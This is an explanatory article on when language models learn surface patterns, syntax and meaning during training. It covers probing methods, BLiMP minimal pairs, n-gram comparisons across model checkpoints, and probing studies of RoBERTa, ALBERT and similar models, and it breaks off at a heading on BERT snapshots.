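# Next-token prediction and the order in which language models learn surface patterns, syntax and meaning

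## The question and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train most current models, including the GPT series, on next-token prediction, in which the model estimates which token comes next in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of one. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of "preposterous", which may be split into the three tokens "prepo", "ster" and "ous".

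Next-token prediction makes no reference to nouns, subjects or meanings, yet the internal states of trained models come to carry information about all of these. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and concluded that the models encode a nontrivial amount of syntactic knowledge. It is less settled when models acquire that knowledge during training. A natural guess is that they learn surface patterns first, syntax second and meaning last. Whether this is right bears on what next-token prediction can teach, but the answer depends a great deal on how one measures the order and on which task the model was trained to do.

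### Two training objectives

During next-token training the model produces, at every position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the average negative log probability of the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all tokens before it)

A language model predicting the sentence "The dogs bark loudly", with each word as one token, might give "dogs" a probability of 0.01 after "The", then "bark" 0.20 and "loudly" 0.05. The loss on these three predictions is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities (4.61, 1.61 and 3.00), which is 3.07. If further training moves probability from "barks" to "bark", so that "bark" now has 0.40, the loss falls to 2.84. The model could make this improvement by learning that plural subjects take plural verbs or by memorising the phrase "dogs bark", and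 the loss on this sentence would be the same in either case.

Masked language modelling instead hides some tokens and trains the model to recover them from the text on both sides. The best-known examples are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successor RoBERTa. BERT's training hides about 15 per cent of the tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as the special case of masked language modelling in which everything to the right of a position is hidden.

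Evidence from one objective may not carry over to the other. In "The ___ bark loudly", a masked model can use the verb to infer that the missing noun is plural, whereas a next-token model has to predict the noun before the verb appears. The layers of the two kinds of network also function differently. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that in next-token models, information about the past fades towards the top while predictions about the future form. In masked models, the lower layers gather context and partly lose the identity of the token, which the top layer then rebuilds. Training times do not translate directly either. In experiments with 100 billion training tokens, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that next-token training was more data-efficient than masked training. These differences matter because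 the literature leans heavily towards masked models. Of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 59 per cent looked only at models that see both sides of a word, 28 per cent only at next-token models, and 13 per cent at both.

### Surface, syntax and several kinds of meaning

Surface features are those visible in the string of tokens without any structure or meaning. In the sentence "The keys that the guard dropped open the old gate", for example, "the" is a frequent word and "guard" stands next to "dropped". An n-gram model uses only surface features, because it predicts a word by counting which words followed the same n−1 words in its training text. Syntax concerns how the words combine. The subject of "open" is "keys", five words back, and a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "opens", because "guard" is singular. Chang and Bergen report that language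 models generally prefer the right verb form in such sentences, though their accuracy varies with the nouns, verbs and distracting words.

Researchers test several aspects of semantics, or meaning, separately. The first is topic, which a reader could guess from the words in any order. The second is word meaning, such as "keys" here referring to the kind that open locks rather than piano keys. The third is who did what to whom, here that the guard dropped the keys. The fourth is inference, such as concluding from the sentence that the guard had the keys at some point. The fifth is the state that a text describes, such as where the keys are after the guard drops them. There is no reason to expect a model to learn all five at the same time, and topic in particular may need little more than word counts.

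The border between syntax and semantics is also not sharp. Words such as "ever" and "any", known as negative polarity items, mostly need a negative or similar expression in the right place earlier in the sentence. Some test suites classify them under semantics. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) points out that they still require knowledge of sentence structure, and Graichen and colleagues place them at the interface of the two. Reclassifying one such test can change whether syntax or semantics appears to be learned first.

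The word "hierarchical" also has two senses in this literature. In the first, the parts of a single sentence form a tree. For example, "the guard dropped" is inside "the keys that the guard dropped", and that whole phrase is the subject of "open". In the second, language has levels, from words through parts of speech and phrases to meaning, with each level built from those below it. Evidence that a model represents trees well is not evidence that it learned these levels from the bottom up, because it could have learned topics before it represented any tree.

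### Layers, checkpoints and probes

A Transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually between ten and a hundred. Every layer mixes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "open" can include information about "keys". The model computes the predicted probabilities from the top layer's vectors.

Layers mark depth within the network at one moment. To follow training over time, researchers use checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of next-token models. They start at steps 0 and 1, double up to step 512, and are then spaced more widely up to step 143,000. The paper's checkpoints for OLMo 2, another next-token model, begin at step 1,000, so they would miss a change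 at step 300 that the Pythia checkpoints would show.

Researchers usually examine a checkpoint with a linear probe. To test for part of speech, for example, they freeze the model, run it on sentences whose words are already labeled "noun", "verb" and so on, and record the vector h of each word at one layer. They then fit a matrix A and an offset b so that Ah + b gives one score per label, with the highest score for the correct one, and measure accuracy on new sentences. Since each score is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, high accuracy suggests that the vector contains the property in an easily readable form. Repeating the procedure at every layer and checkpoint shows where and when the property became readable.

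### Three doubts about probes

The probe is a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task on its own. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the probe on these labels as well. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

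They ran the test on ELMo, a pre-Transformer network that combines a left-to-right and a right-to-left language model. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 on the real labels and 92.8 on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6) but higher selectivity (31.4).

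*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, that a representation cannot help predict random labels, after its own method did well on the control task even though other tests had shown the method to be selective. Control tasks are still in general use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining the internals of AI systems, presents them. Studies of training can also use the untrained network at step 0 as a baseline.

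A second difficulty is that two probes can reach similar accuracy even if one uses a simple rule and the other a complicated one that needed many examples to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the word vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but the message must also account for the probe itself. The total length, called the codelength, has two parts. The first is the probe's prediction loss in bits, the same kind of quantity as the training loss above, and the second grows with the probe's complexity. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5 per cent for real parts of speech and 91.9 per cent for random labels, while the codelengths differed much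 more, at 85 and 470 kilobits respectively.

Neither tool shows whether the model uses the information a probe finds. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) conceded that observing a pattern with their probes does not tell us how the network uses it. Finding out requires an intervention, which means changing the model's training or internal states and then observing its behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), for example, removes the part-of-speech information from a word's vector, passes the altered vector to the layer that predicts words, and compares the predictions before and after. If they do not get worse, the model was probably not relying on that information. Graichen and colleagues found interventions in only 19 per cent of the studies they reviewed.

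### Testing behaviour with minimal pairs

Researchers can also test a model without examining its internal states, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences of a minimal pair. The sentences differ in one detail, and only one is grammatical, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. For a next-token model, the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities. A masked model does not provide this product, so researchers hide one word at a time and add up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

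*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the standard English collection, with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs grouped into 12 phenomena. Guessing gives 50 per cent. In the original tests, a 5-gram model, which relies on counts of short word sequences, scored 61.2, already well above chance. GPT-2, an early next-token Transformer, scored 81.5, and individual people scored 88.6. The gap between the two models was wider on subject-verb agreement, where the 5-gram model scored 60.3 and GPT-2 scored 89.0.

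Those scores are out of date, as Graichen and colleagues found the best Transformers at or above human level in 7 of the 11 categories they compared. Smaller models still score unevenly, however. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a 500-million-parameter baseline model that scores 95.6 on agreement between determiner and noun ("that chair", "those chairs") and 57.0 on negative polarity items.

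BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that they often have low structural diversity and implausible content. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the objection about implausible content, arguing that both sentences of a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability should still reflect the grammar. The objection about structural diversity still holds. BLiMP also tests little about meaning in the senses listed above, so other tests are needed for that.

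Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of probe for sentence structure on 32 models, covering both training objectives, and tested whether probe accuracy predicted accuracy on the minimal pairs in BLiMP. None of the three showed a statistically significant relation across the full benchmark, so an order of learning found with probes cannot be assumed to match the order found in behaviour. The study compared finished models, which leaves open whether the two measures rise together while a single model trains.

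### What "learned first" can mean

Even on a single test, "first" can mean three things. One is onset, the training step at which a score first rises above its starting level by a stated margin. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for constructions such as "let alone", using Pythia and a pair of models trained with different objectives. Accuracy on BLiMP levelled off well before accuracy on the constructions rose above chance, and the models learned the form of the constructions before their meaning.

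Other studies measure when a score gets close to its final value. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, counted the updates that RoBERTa needed to reach 90, 95 or 97 per cent of its best score on each test. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, marked when BERT reached 90 and 95 per cent of its maximum. The two criteria can give different results, as the following invented learning curves show.

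| Training step | Verb agreement (invented accuracy, %) | Word meaning (invented accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 51 |
| 2,000 | 64 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 70 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 76 | 78 |
| 50,000 | 88 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 95 | 80 |

If onset means a rise of at least five points, agreement comes first, at step 1,000, and word meaning follows at step 2,000. If onset means reaching 90 per cent of the final score, word meaning comes first, because it passes its threshold of 72 by step 5,000, while agreement passes its threshold of 85.5 only by step 50,000. The 90 per cent criterion can also mislead when the final score is close to chance. A two-choice test that ends at 55 per cent has a threshold of 49.5, which the model passes before training begins because guessing already gives 50.

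The third meaning is the shallowest layer of a finished model at which a property becomes readable, so it concerns depth rather than time. Tenney and colleagues found such an order in BERT, with parts of speech in the lowest layers, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The exact layers depended on the measure. In the 24-layer version, layers 1 to 7 brought the largest gains in accuracy for many tasks, but the probes relied most on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that shallow statistics can resolve.

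This order of layers can differ from the order of learning, so a map of the layers in a finished model is a poor record of how they developed. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that in Pythia 6.9B, a next-token model, the component of the internal vectors tied to syntax peaked much earlier in training than the component tied to meaning. At step 512, the syntactic component had already grown massively, but it was distributed across the layers differently than at the end of training.

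## Word frequency and short sequences come first: 1,418 model snapshots compared with n-grams

Counts of words and short word sequences account for most of what a next-token model predicts early in training. The evidence comes from comparing checkpoints with n-gram models. These range from the unigram model (n = 1), which uses only word frequency, through the bigram model (n = 2), to the 5-gram model. All the language models in this section learned by next-token prediction.

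### From single words to short phrases

The text generated at different checkpoints hints at the order in which models learn. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model five times, each time with different random starting weights and a different data order, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 per cent of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". At step 10,000, a model completed "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life."

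They then calculated the surprisal (negative log probability) of one million tokens of unseen text at every checkpoint, and correlated these values with those of n-gram models built from the same training data. The correlation with the unigram model peaked at around step 1,000, followed by the peaks for bigrams, trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams, in that order. The models were already producing short phrases when they most resembled the unigram model, so the stages overlap.

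Frequency also largely predicts when a model learns a particular token. Chang and colleagues counted a token as learned at the step where its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. Token frequency explained 76 per cent of the variation in these steps, and adding five more predictors, including 5-gram probability and part of speech, raised this only to 78 per cent. However, the halfway criterion favours frequency, because a model can meet it for a very common token just by learning how common the token is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance surprisal is 15.6 bits. If "the" makes up one token in twenty, a model that has learned only this assigns it a surprisal of 4.3 bits, well past the halfway mark.

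A model can pass some tests of grammar using word frequency alone. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested small Transformers throughout training on the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP. A unigram model, which ignores context, scores 100 per cent on seven of the sets, 98.1 on another and 0 on eight. Their four-layer GPT-2 succeeded from the outset on six of the eight sets where the unigram model does well. On three of the sets where the unigram model scores 0, the GPT-2 also started at 0 and improved only later. Early success on a minimal pair is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned syntax. In one set on reflexive pronouns, always choosing "she" or "he" over "herself" or "himself" gives a perfect score, and the GPT-2 did well there at first and then got worse.

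Choshen and colleagues' main result is that different models do well and badly on the same sets once they reach the same overall quality. At equal loss, the accuracies of the four-layer GPT-2 and a twelve-layer one on the 67 sets correlated above 0.9. Training on different texts lowered the agreement between models somewhat, but this effect shrank as training went on. They also trained a "bag of words" variant that ignored word order. At first the ordinary model resembled this variant more than any n-gram model. Later it resembled the n-gram models more. Later still that resemblance also weakened, while the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree became a better predictor of how difficult it was for the model.

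Such a correlation doesn't show whether the model uses the n-gram statistics or something correlated with them. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by generating text from n-gram models and measuring the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. Text from a unigram model has the right word frequencies but no other regularity, so a model can do well on it only by predicting from frequency. Text from a bigram model also has realistic pairs of neighbouring words.

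On both unigram and bigram text, Pythia's loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The low point came earlier on unigram text. The rise is consistent with the models starting to rely on longer-range connections, which the artificial text lacks. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the second fall reflects in-context learning, in which a model adjusts its predictions to the text it has just processed. This explanation fits the results for the largest Pythia model, whose loss on bigram text began to decrease from earlier to later tokens in a sequence only after step 8,000. Loss did not rise on text from trigram and 4-gram models, although on trigram text it levelled off at about the step where the unigram and bigram losses rose.

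### Comparing the snapshots

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 model snapshots to find out how general this sequence is in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Each snapshot is one training run at one checkpoint. They used existing Pythia and Open-GPT2 models, and trained the three "Parc" groups themselves so that models with different architectures would process the same text in the same order.

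| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Training runs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | 14 million to 12 billion, in ten sizes | 10 per size up to 410 million, 1 per larger size | The Pile |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117 and 345 million | 4 per size | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Mamba | Mamba | 130 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
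| Parc-RWKV | RWKV | 169 million | 6 | OpenWebText |

Unlike Transformers, Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next, so a pattern that appears in all three is unlikely to be caused by something specific to Transformers.

Michaelov and colleagues picked one word at random, in fifth position or later, from each of a set of ordinary web sentences. They then recorded the log probability that every snapshot assigned to that word given the words before it. They discarded a sentence if it, or the part of it up to the chosen word, occurred in either training corpus, so that a model could not score well by having memorised the passage. This left 77,999 words for the main analysis and 39,474 for checking it.

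For each word they computed n-gram probabilities from n = 1 to n = 5 by counting in the training text:

p(word | previous n−1 words) = count(previous n−1 words, then word) / count(previous n−1 words)

Many five-word sequences never occur even in a very large corpus, and a count of zero would make the log probability infinite. When a sequence has no count, the method drops the earliest word, uses the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by 0.4, repeating this down to a single word if necessary. The results do not add up to one, so they are strictly scores rather than probabilities.

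To measure similarity in meaning, they used fastText, an earlier method that gives each word one fixed vector, with similar vectors for words that appear in similar surroundings. They averaged the vectors of all the words before the test word and took the cosine of the angle between this average and the test word's vector. After a sentence opening about a chef and a kitchen, "soup" would score higher than "engine". The plain average does not depend on word order, but a second version gives later words more weight. They repeated the calculation with two sets of vectors, one trained on Wikipedia and one on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

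### Three phases

In every group of models, the correlation with unigram probability peaked first, then with bigram probability, and so on up to 5-grams. For Pythia, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the bigram and trigram correlations peaked at around training step 1,000.

These correlations overlap, because a frequent word also tends to have a high bigram probability. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) writes this as a sum:

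log p(word | previous word) = log p(word) + association between the two words

Even a model that had learned only word frequencies would correlate with the bigram model through the first term. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to each snapshot, to see what each predictor contributes when the others are held fixed:

model's log probability = b₁ × unigram log probability + b₂ × 5-gram log probability + b₃ × similarity to context + constant

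They put all the variables on a common scale first, so the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ are comparable. The weights change in three phases over training.

In phase 1, the weight on word frequency climbs steeply from about zero and the weight on similarity rises with it, while the 5-gram weight dips slightly below zero. In phase 2, the frequency weight falls and the 5-gram weight climbs sharply. In phase 3, all the weights begin to level off. The frequency weight never returns to zero, so the models keep giving common words more probability than they would get from the 5-gram counts alone. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found a matching structure inside the models. A single direction in Pythia's vectors comes to encode word frequency within a few thousand training steps, and finished models from several other families also have such a direction.

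The regression fits best when the frequency weight is at its peak. At that point R², the share of variance in the model's log probabilities that the three predictors explain, is between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model. It then drops, but after the first few dozen training steps it stays at or above 0.5, even in the largest models. The fit was almost the same on held-out words, and it hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues took the n-gram counts from the corpus the model had not trained on.

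The predictions of larger models shift further from short sequences, while smaller models keep a larger weight on word frequency and gain less on 5-grams. R² also falls most in the largest Pythia models. In the same phase, these models begin to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so their predictions probably reflect cues that the three predictors miss. The effect of size on timing is less clear. Larger Pythia models generally enter the phases earlier than smaller ones, but of the two Open-GPT2 sizes, the smaller enters them earlier.

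### Where a bigram and a grammatical rule part

Even a model with perfect grammar would give high probability to words that often follow the preceding ones, because most of the text that n-grams count is grammatical. An R² above 0.5 therefore does not mean that a model computes n-grams for half of its predictions. Telling grammar and n-grams apart requires sentences in which they predict different words. Linguists have long used openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be "are" although the nearest noun is singular. The following table works through the n-gram predictions with invented probabilities.

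| n | Preceding words used | p("is") | p("are") | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.010 | 0.005 | is |
| 2 | cabinet | 0.040 | 0.004 | is |
| 3 | the cabinet | 0.050 | 0.004 | is |
| 4 | to the cabinet | 0.060 | 0.005 | is |
| 5 | keys to the cabinet | 0.024 | 0.150 | are |

The n-gram models predict "is" up to n = 4. At n = 5 the window includes the subject, "keys". In this invented corpus "keys to the cabinet is" never occurs, so its score is 0.4 times the 4-gram value of 0.060, or 0.024, and "are" scores higher. The 5-gram model gets the right answer without identifying the subject. If the opening becomes "The keys to the old cabinet", the four preceding words are "to the old cabinet", which exclude "keys", and the prediction will most likely return to "is". A model that has learned subject-verb agreement should predict "are" both times. The 5-gram weight in the regression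 cannot distinguish such a model from one that relies on 5-gram counts, because in most sentences the verb is close to its subject and both methods give the same answer.

Early language models did poorly on sentences of this kind. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts a 2016 experiment by Linzen and colleagues with an LSTM, a pre-Transformer network. With four misleading nouns between subject and verb, its language-model version did much worse than chance, as expected if it followed the nearby nouns. Current Transformers usually get the agreement right, but nearby nouns still affect their predictions. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), all the models predicted the correct verb form better than the incorrect one overall. Yet after a singular subject, as in "the slogan on the posters", the plural noun made the ungrammatical "were"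 less surprising by about 2.4 bits. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), which tracks different versions of such sentences separately over training, suggests that models may rely on more specific patterns or surface cues rather than a general agreement rule.

An early preference for the local pattern sometimes lasts to the end of training. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model with the design of Meta's OPT on 100 million words. On 24 of BLiMP's 67 sets, it favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early in training and at the end. One of these sets tests agreement when a relative clause puts a misleading noun next to the verb, and there the bigrams predict the model's error. Other failures had different explanations, such as odd test sentences or verbs that differed between the two halves of a pair. The model's overall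 accuracy on BLiMP was lower than that of the original 5-gram model, so the result may not carry over to models with much more training.

### Similarity in meaning within the first hundred steps

In phase 1, the models learn more than word frequency. Their predictions begin to correlate with similarity to the context after the first 10 to 100 steps, and similarity still has a positive weight in the regression after accounting for frequency and 5-grams. This similarity reflects meaning only in the crude sense of topic, but the models pick it up while they are still learning word frequency, the simplest surface feature, and before the 5-gram weight starts to rise. That is hard to reconcile with an order in which all semantics comes after syntax. Choshen and colleagues' finding that models resemble a bag-of-words model early in training is further evidence against that order.

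Each Pythia step processes about 2 million tokens, compared with some 33,000 in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. The first 100 Pythia steps therefore cover as much text as about 6,000 of theirs, which makes the finding compatible with GPT-2 models that produce little but "the" and commas at step 100.

Word frequency may still explain part of the early similarity effect. Similarity scores from the Common Crawl vectors correlate with frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, possibly because rare words get poorer vectors. If the regression controls for frequency imperfectly, the similarity weight would include some of frequency's effect. The Wikipedia vectors provide better evidence of a similarity effect because their scores correlate with frequency at only 0.34 to 0.35, and the similarity weight still appears. Part of the effect could also come from pairs of words that often occur together, because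 the regression includes no bigram term. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence that similarity plays a causal role in the predictions.

### How much the training task explains

Michaelov and colleagues suggest from these results that next-token prediction itself may be the largest factor behind the phases, "and perhaps the decisive one". The architectures did agree closely. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities of the Parc Transformers, Mamba and RWKV models correlated at 0.93 or higher at every step, both within and across architectures.

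The study varied the architecture, corpus and size of the models, but not the task. It is good evidence that the phases do not depend on the factors it varied. It cannot show whether they depend on the task or on something else all the models shared, such as English text or training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly at each step to reduce the loss. The image experiments by Belrose and colleagues suggest a broader cause. They trained networks to classify pictures, a different task on different data. These networks also relied first on simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel, and only later on relations among pixels. For text, they proved that n-gram frequencies are the counterpart of these statistics. The next-token loss may well favour frequent patterns, since they contribute to it more often than rare ones, but the same would be true of many other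 losses.

The evidence also leaves out late training for Mamba and RWKV, which trained for only 4,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia. The regression includes n-grams only up to n = 5, so it cannot show whether large models go on to learn longer sequences or turn to grammatical structure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Transformer on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped within a short period and then levelled off. The timing of the drop was consistent with both the token's frequency and the length of the n-gram it depended on.

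The correlations also do not show that n-gram learning makes later abilities possible. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a test, because it used n-gram statistics measured before training to predict when Pythia models would learn particular facts. The predictions accounted for 78 to 79 per cent of the variance in the learning curves, but they covered facts rather than grammar, and only models of up to 410 million parameters. Michaelov and colleagues note in their conference poster that benchmark scores mostly rise after the models have learned 5-grams, but leave open whether that stage is necessary. To find out, researchers would have to prevent a model from going through the n-gram phases during training and see whether the later abilities still appear.

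## RoBERTa and BERT probed throughout training

The n-gram comparisons show what a model predicts, but not whether its internal states distinguish nouns from verbs or subjects from objects. Researchers have tested for these distinctions by probing checkpoints from training. Most studies used masked models, mainly BERT and RoBERTa, but the earliest used a recurrent network trained to predict the next word.

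### Part of speech before topic in a recurrent network

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained a two-layer LSTM to predict the next word. They made 50 training passes over 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia and examined the network after each pass.

They trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict a label for the next word, then measured how closely the language model's internal states resembled those of each tagger. The labels covered part of speech, word-level semantic categories and topic, with topic defined as which of 100 long Wikipedia articles the word came from. They used this comparison instead of a probe, reasoning that a model that represents parts of speech should resemble a network trained to predict them.

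The similarity measure comes from *SVCCA* (2017). Both networks process the same text, so every word has a vector in each. The method first discards the directions along which the vectors hardly vary, keeping 99 per cent of the variance. It then looks for one direction in each network such that the two sets of projections correlate as strongly as possible, and repeats this for further pairs of directions. The score is the average of the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on:

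similarity = (1/m) × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ)

Here m is the size of the smaller layer. In practice the score stays well below 1. Two language models with the same design and data but different starting weights scored only about 0.64.

In the recurrent layers, the model was most similar to the tagger for a coarse set of 17 parts of speech and less similar to the taggers for semantic categories. Similarity was lowest for topic and took the longest to stabilise. The model resembled the topic tagger less than it resembled a tagger trained on shuffled topic labels. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the network learns part of speech early and topic later, as it gets better at retaining distant words. They warned against inferring that learning syntax helps the model learn meaning, because frequent and unambiguous features might instead slow the learning of rarer ones. Coarse parts of speech also no longer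 had the highest similarity when the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next.

They also tried ordinary probes on the same checkpoints and got nearly flat curves, even though the language model was still improving. They took this as evidence that probes are unsuitable for studying learning, but the flat curves could have two other causes. Their first measurement came only after 227 million tokens, so the steepest gains may already have been over. Their probe also had a nonlinear layer, and Liu and colleagues later found that nonlinear probes could score close to their maximum even on an untrained RoBERTa.

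### Syntax and meaning together in ALBERT

By contrast, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, concluded that syntactic and semantic knowledge develop simultaneously. They trained ALBERT, a masked model similar to BERT but with the same weights in every layer, for a million steps and applied linear probes to single layers. Two probes tested syntax (part of speech and phrase type) and two tested meaning (semantic roles and coreference). All four scores followed similar curves. Chiang and colleagues saw similar trends in BERT and in ELECTRA, which learns to detect replaced words.

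The two syntactic scores rose quickly during the first 100,000 steps and then stayed level, while the semantic role score peaked at around 150,000 steps and then declined slightly. If the model learned syntax and semantic roles in a particular order within the first few thousand steps, that order would be hard to see on a graph that covers a million.

Chiang and colleagues found a clearer order among classes of words. ALBERT first learned to reproduce function words, such as determiners and prepositions, from its own output vectors, followed by verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns. It learned to predict masked words in a similar order, but more slowly. Frequency explains part of this order, since ALBERT learned verb forms from most to least common. But it did not clearly learn words ranked around 300th in frequency earlier than words ranked around 1,550th.

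### Grammar, facts and reasoning in RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of knowledge. They trained a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa on 205 gigabytes of text for a million updates, using only masked language modelling, and ran five sets of tests on about 62 checkpoints.

| Package | What it tests | Method | Training needed for 97% of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKT | parts of speech, phrases, names, dependencies | linear probe | 20% |
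| BLiMP | grammatical minimal pairs | compare sentence scores | 36% |
| LAMA | facts and some common sense | fill in a blank | over half on most tests |
| CAT | common sense | compare sentence scores | over half on most tests |
| oLMpics | reasoning | choose a word for a blank | many tests show no stable learning |

Liu and colleagues describe the first result as 97 per cent of the improvement occurring within 20 per cent of training, but their stated criterion is 97 per cent of the best score, which is easier to meet. For example, a probe that starts at 60 and has a best score of 95 meets the criterion at 92.2, after 92 per cent of its improvement. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the gap between grammar and facts is large.

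The two linguistic test packages, LKT and BLiMP, contain easy and hard tests. RoBERTa learned BLiMP's irregular verb forms and subject-verb agreement at least as fast as the properties in LKT, but took longer to learn other minimal pairs. Facts and common sense improved more slowly and less steadily. One likely reason is that nearly every sentence gives the model practice with grammar, whereas a particular fact may appear in only a few. Evidence from different training texts is consistent with this. When Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on Wikipedia, news and stories, the broad order of learning stayed the same, but the choice of text affected factual knowledge most. The model trained on stories learned facts especially slowly. The Wikipedia model had an advantage because most of the factual questions came from Wikipedia.

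On reasoning, RoBERTa did no better than guessing at comparing the sizes of objects. At judging whether something is always, sometimes or never true, it scored highest before any training. These results concern a small masked model from 2021 that had to answer by filling in a blank, and they do not describe current systems.

The study provides little direct evidence on whether models learn syntax before semantics, although it is often cited on that question. The categories learned most slowly were facts, common sense and reasoning, which go beyond the meaning of a sentence. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the checkpoints, training all the weights further on a labelled task. With this method, sentiment classification reached 97 per cent of its best score after 32 per cent of the original training. That is slightly earlier than the BLiMP average, although sentiment is a matter of meaning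 and BLiMP mostly tests grammar.

### The rediscovery hypothesis

Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, compared syntax and semantics more directly. They trained RoBERTa for hundreds of passes over a smaller collection of Wikipedia text and probed the checkpoints. Probing scores for parts of speech, phrases and grammatical dependencies peaked after 30 to 60 passes, while scores for named entities and semantic roles kept improving.

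The result for semantic roles conflicts with the early peak in ALBERT. The models, training texts and probes all differed. Chiang and colleagues probed one layer at a time, so a fall in the score could mean the information had moved to another layer. They describe the decline as a loss of information in particular layers.

Nikoulina and colleagues tested the hypothesis in their paper's title, that language models must rediscover linguistic structure to do well at their training task. They removed growing shares of the weights from trained models. Removing up to 60 per cent did little harm to word prediction. Beyond that, scores on linguistic probes mostly fell as prediction got worse. This supports a link between word prediction and linguistic structure, though removing weights may damage both without one depending on the other.

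They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose T is a set of labels for a text W, such as its parts of speech. The share of the text's information that the labels carry is

ρ = I(T; W) / H(W)

where H(W) is the information in the text and I(T; W) is the information that labels and text have in common. If one removes all information about T from a word's vector, the prediction loss should rise by at least roughly H(W) × ρ plus a constant. Labels that carry more information about the text are therefore more costly to lose.

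The proof requires ρ > 1 − σ, where σ is the information a word's vector carries about that word, divided by the information in the whole sentence. One word carries little of a long sentence's information, so σ is small and the condition is hard to meet. The argument also applies to any informative labels, linguistic or not, and it concerns what a model needs to predict well, not when the model learns it.

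### 290 snapshots of BERT

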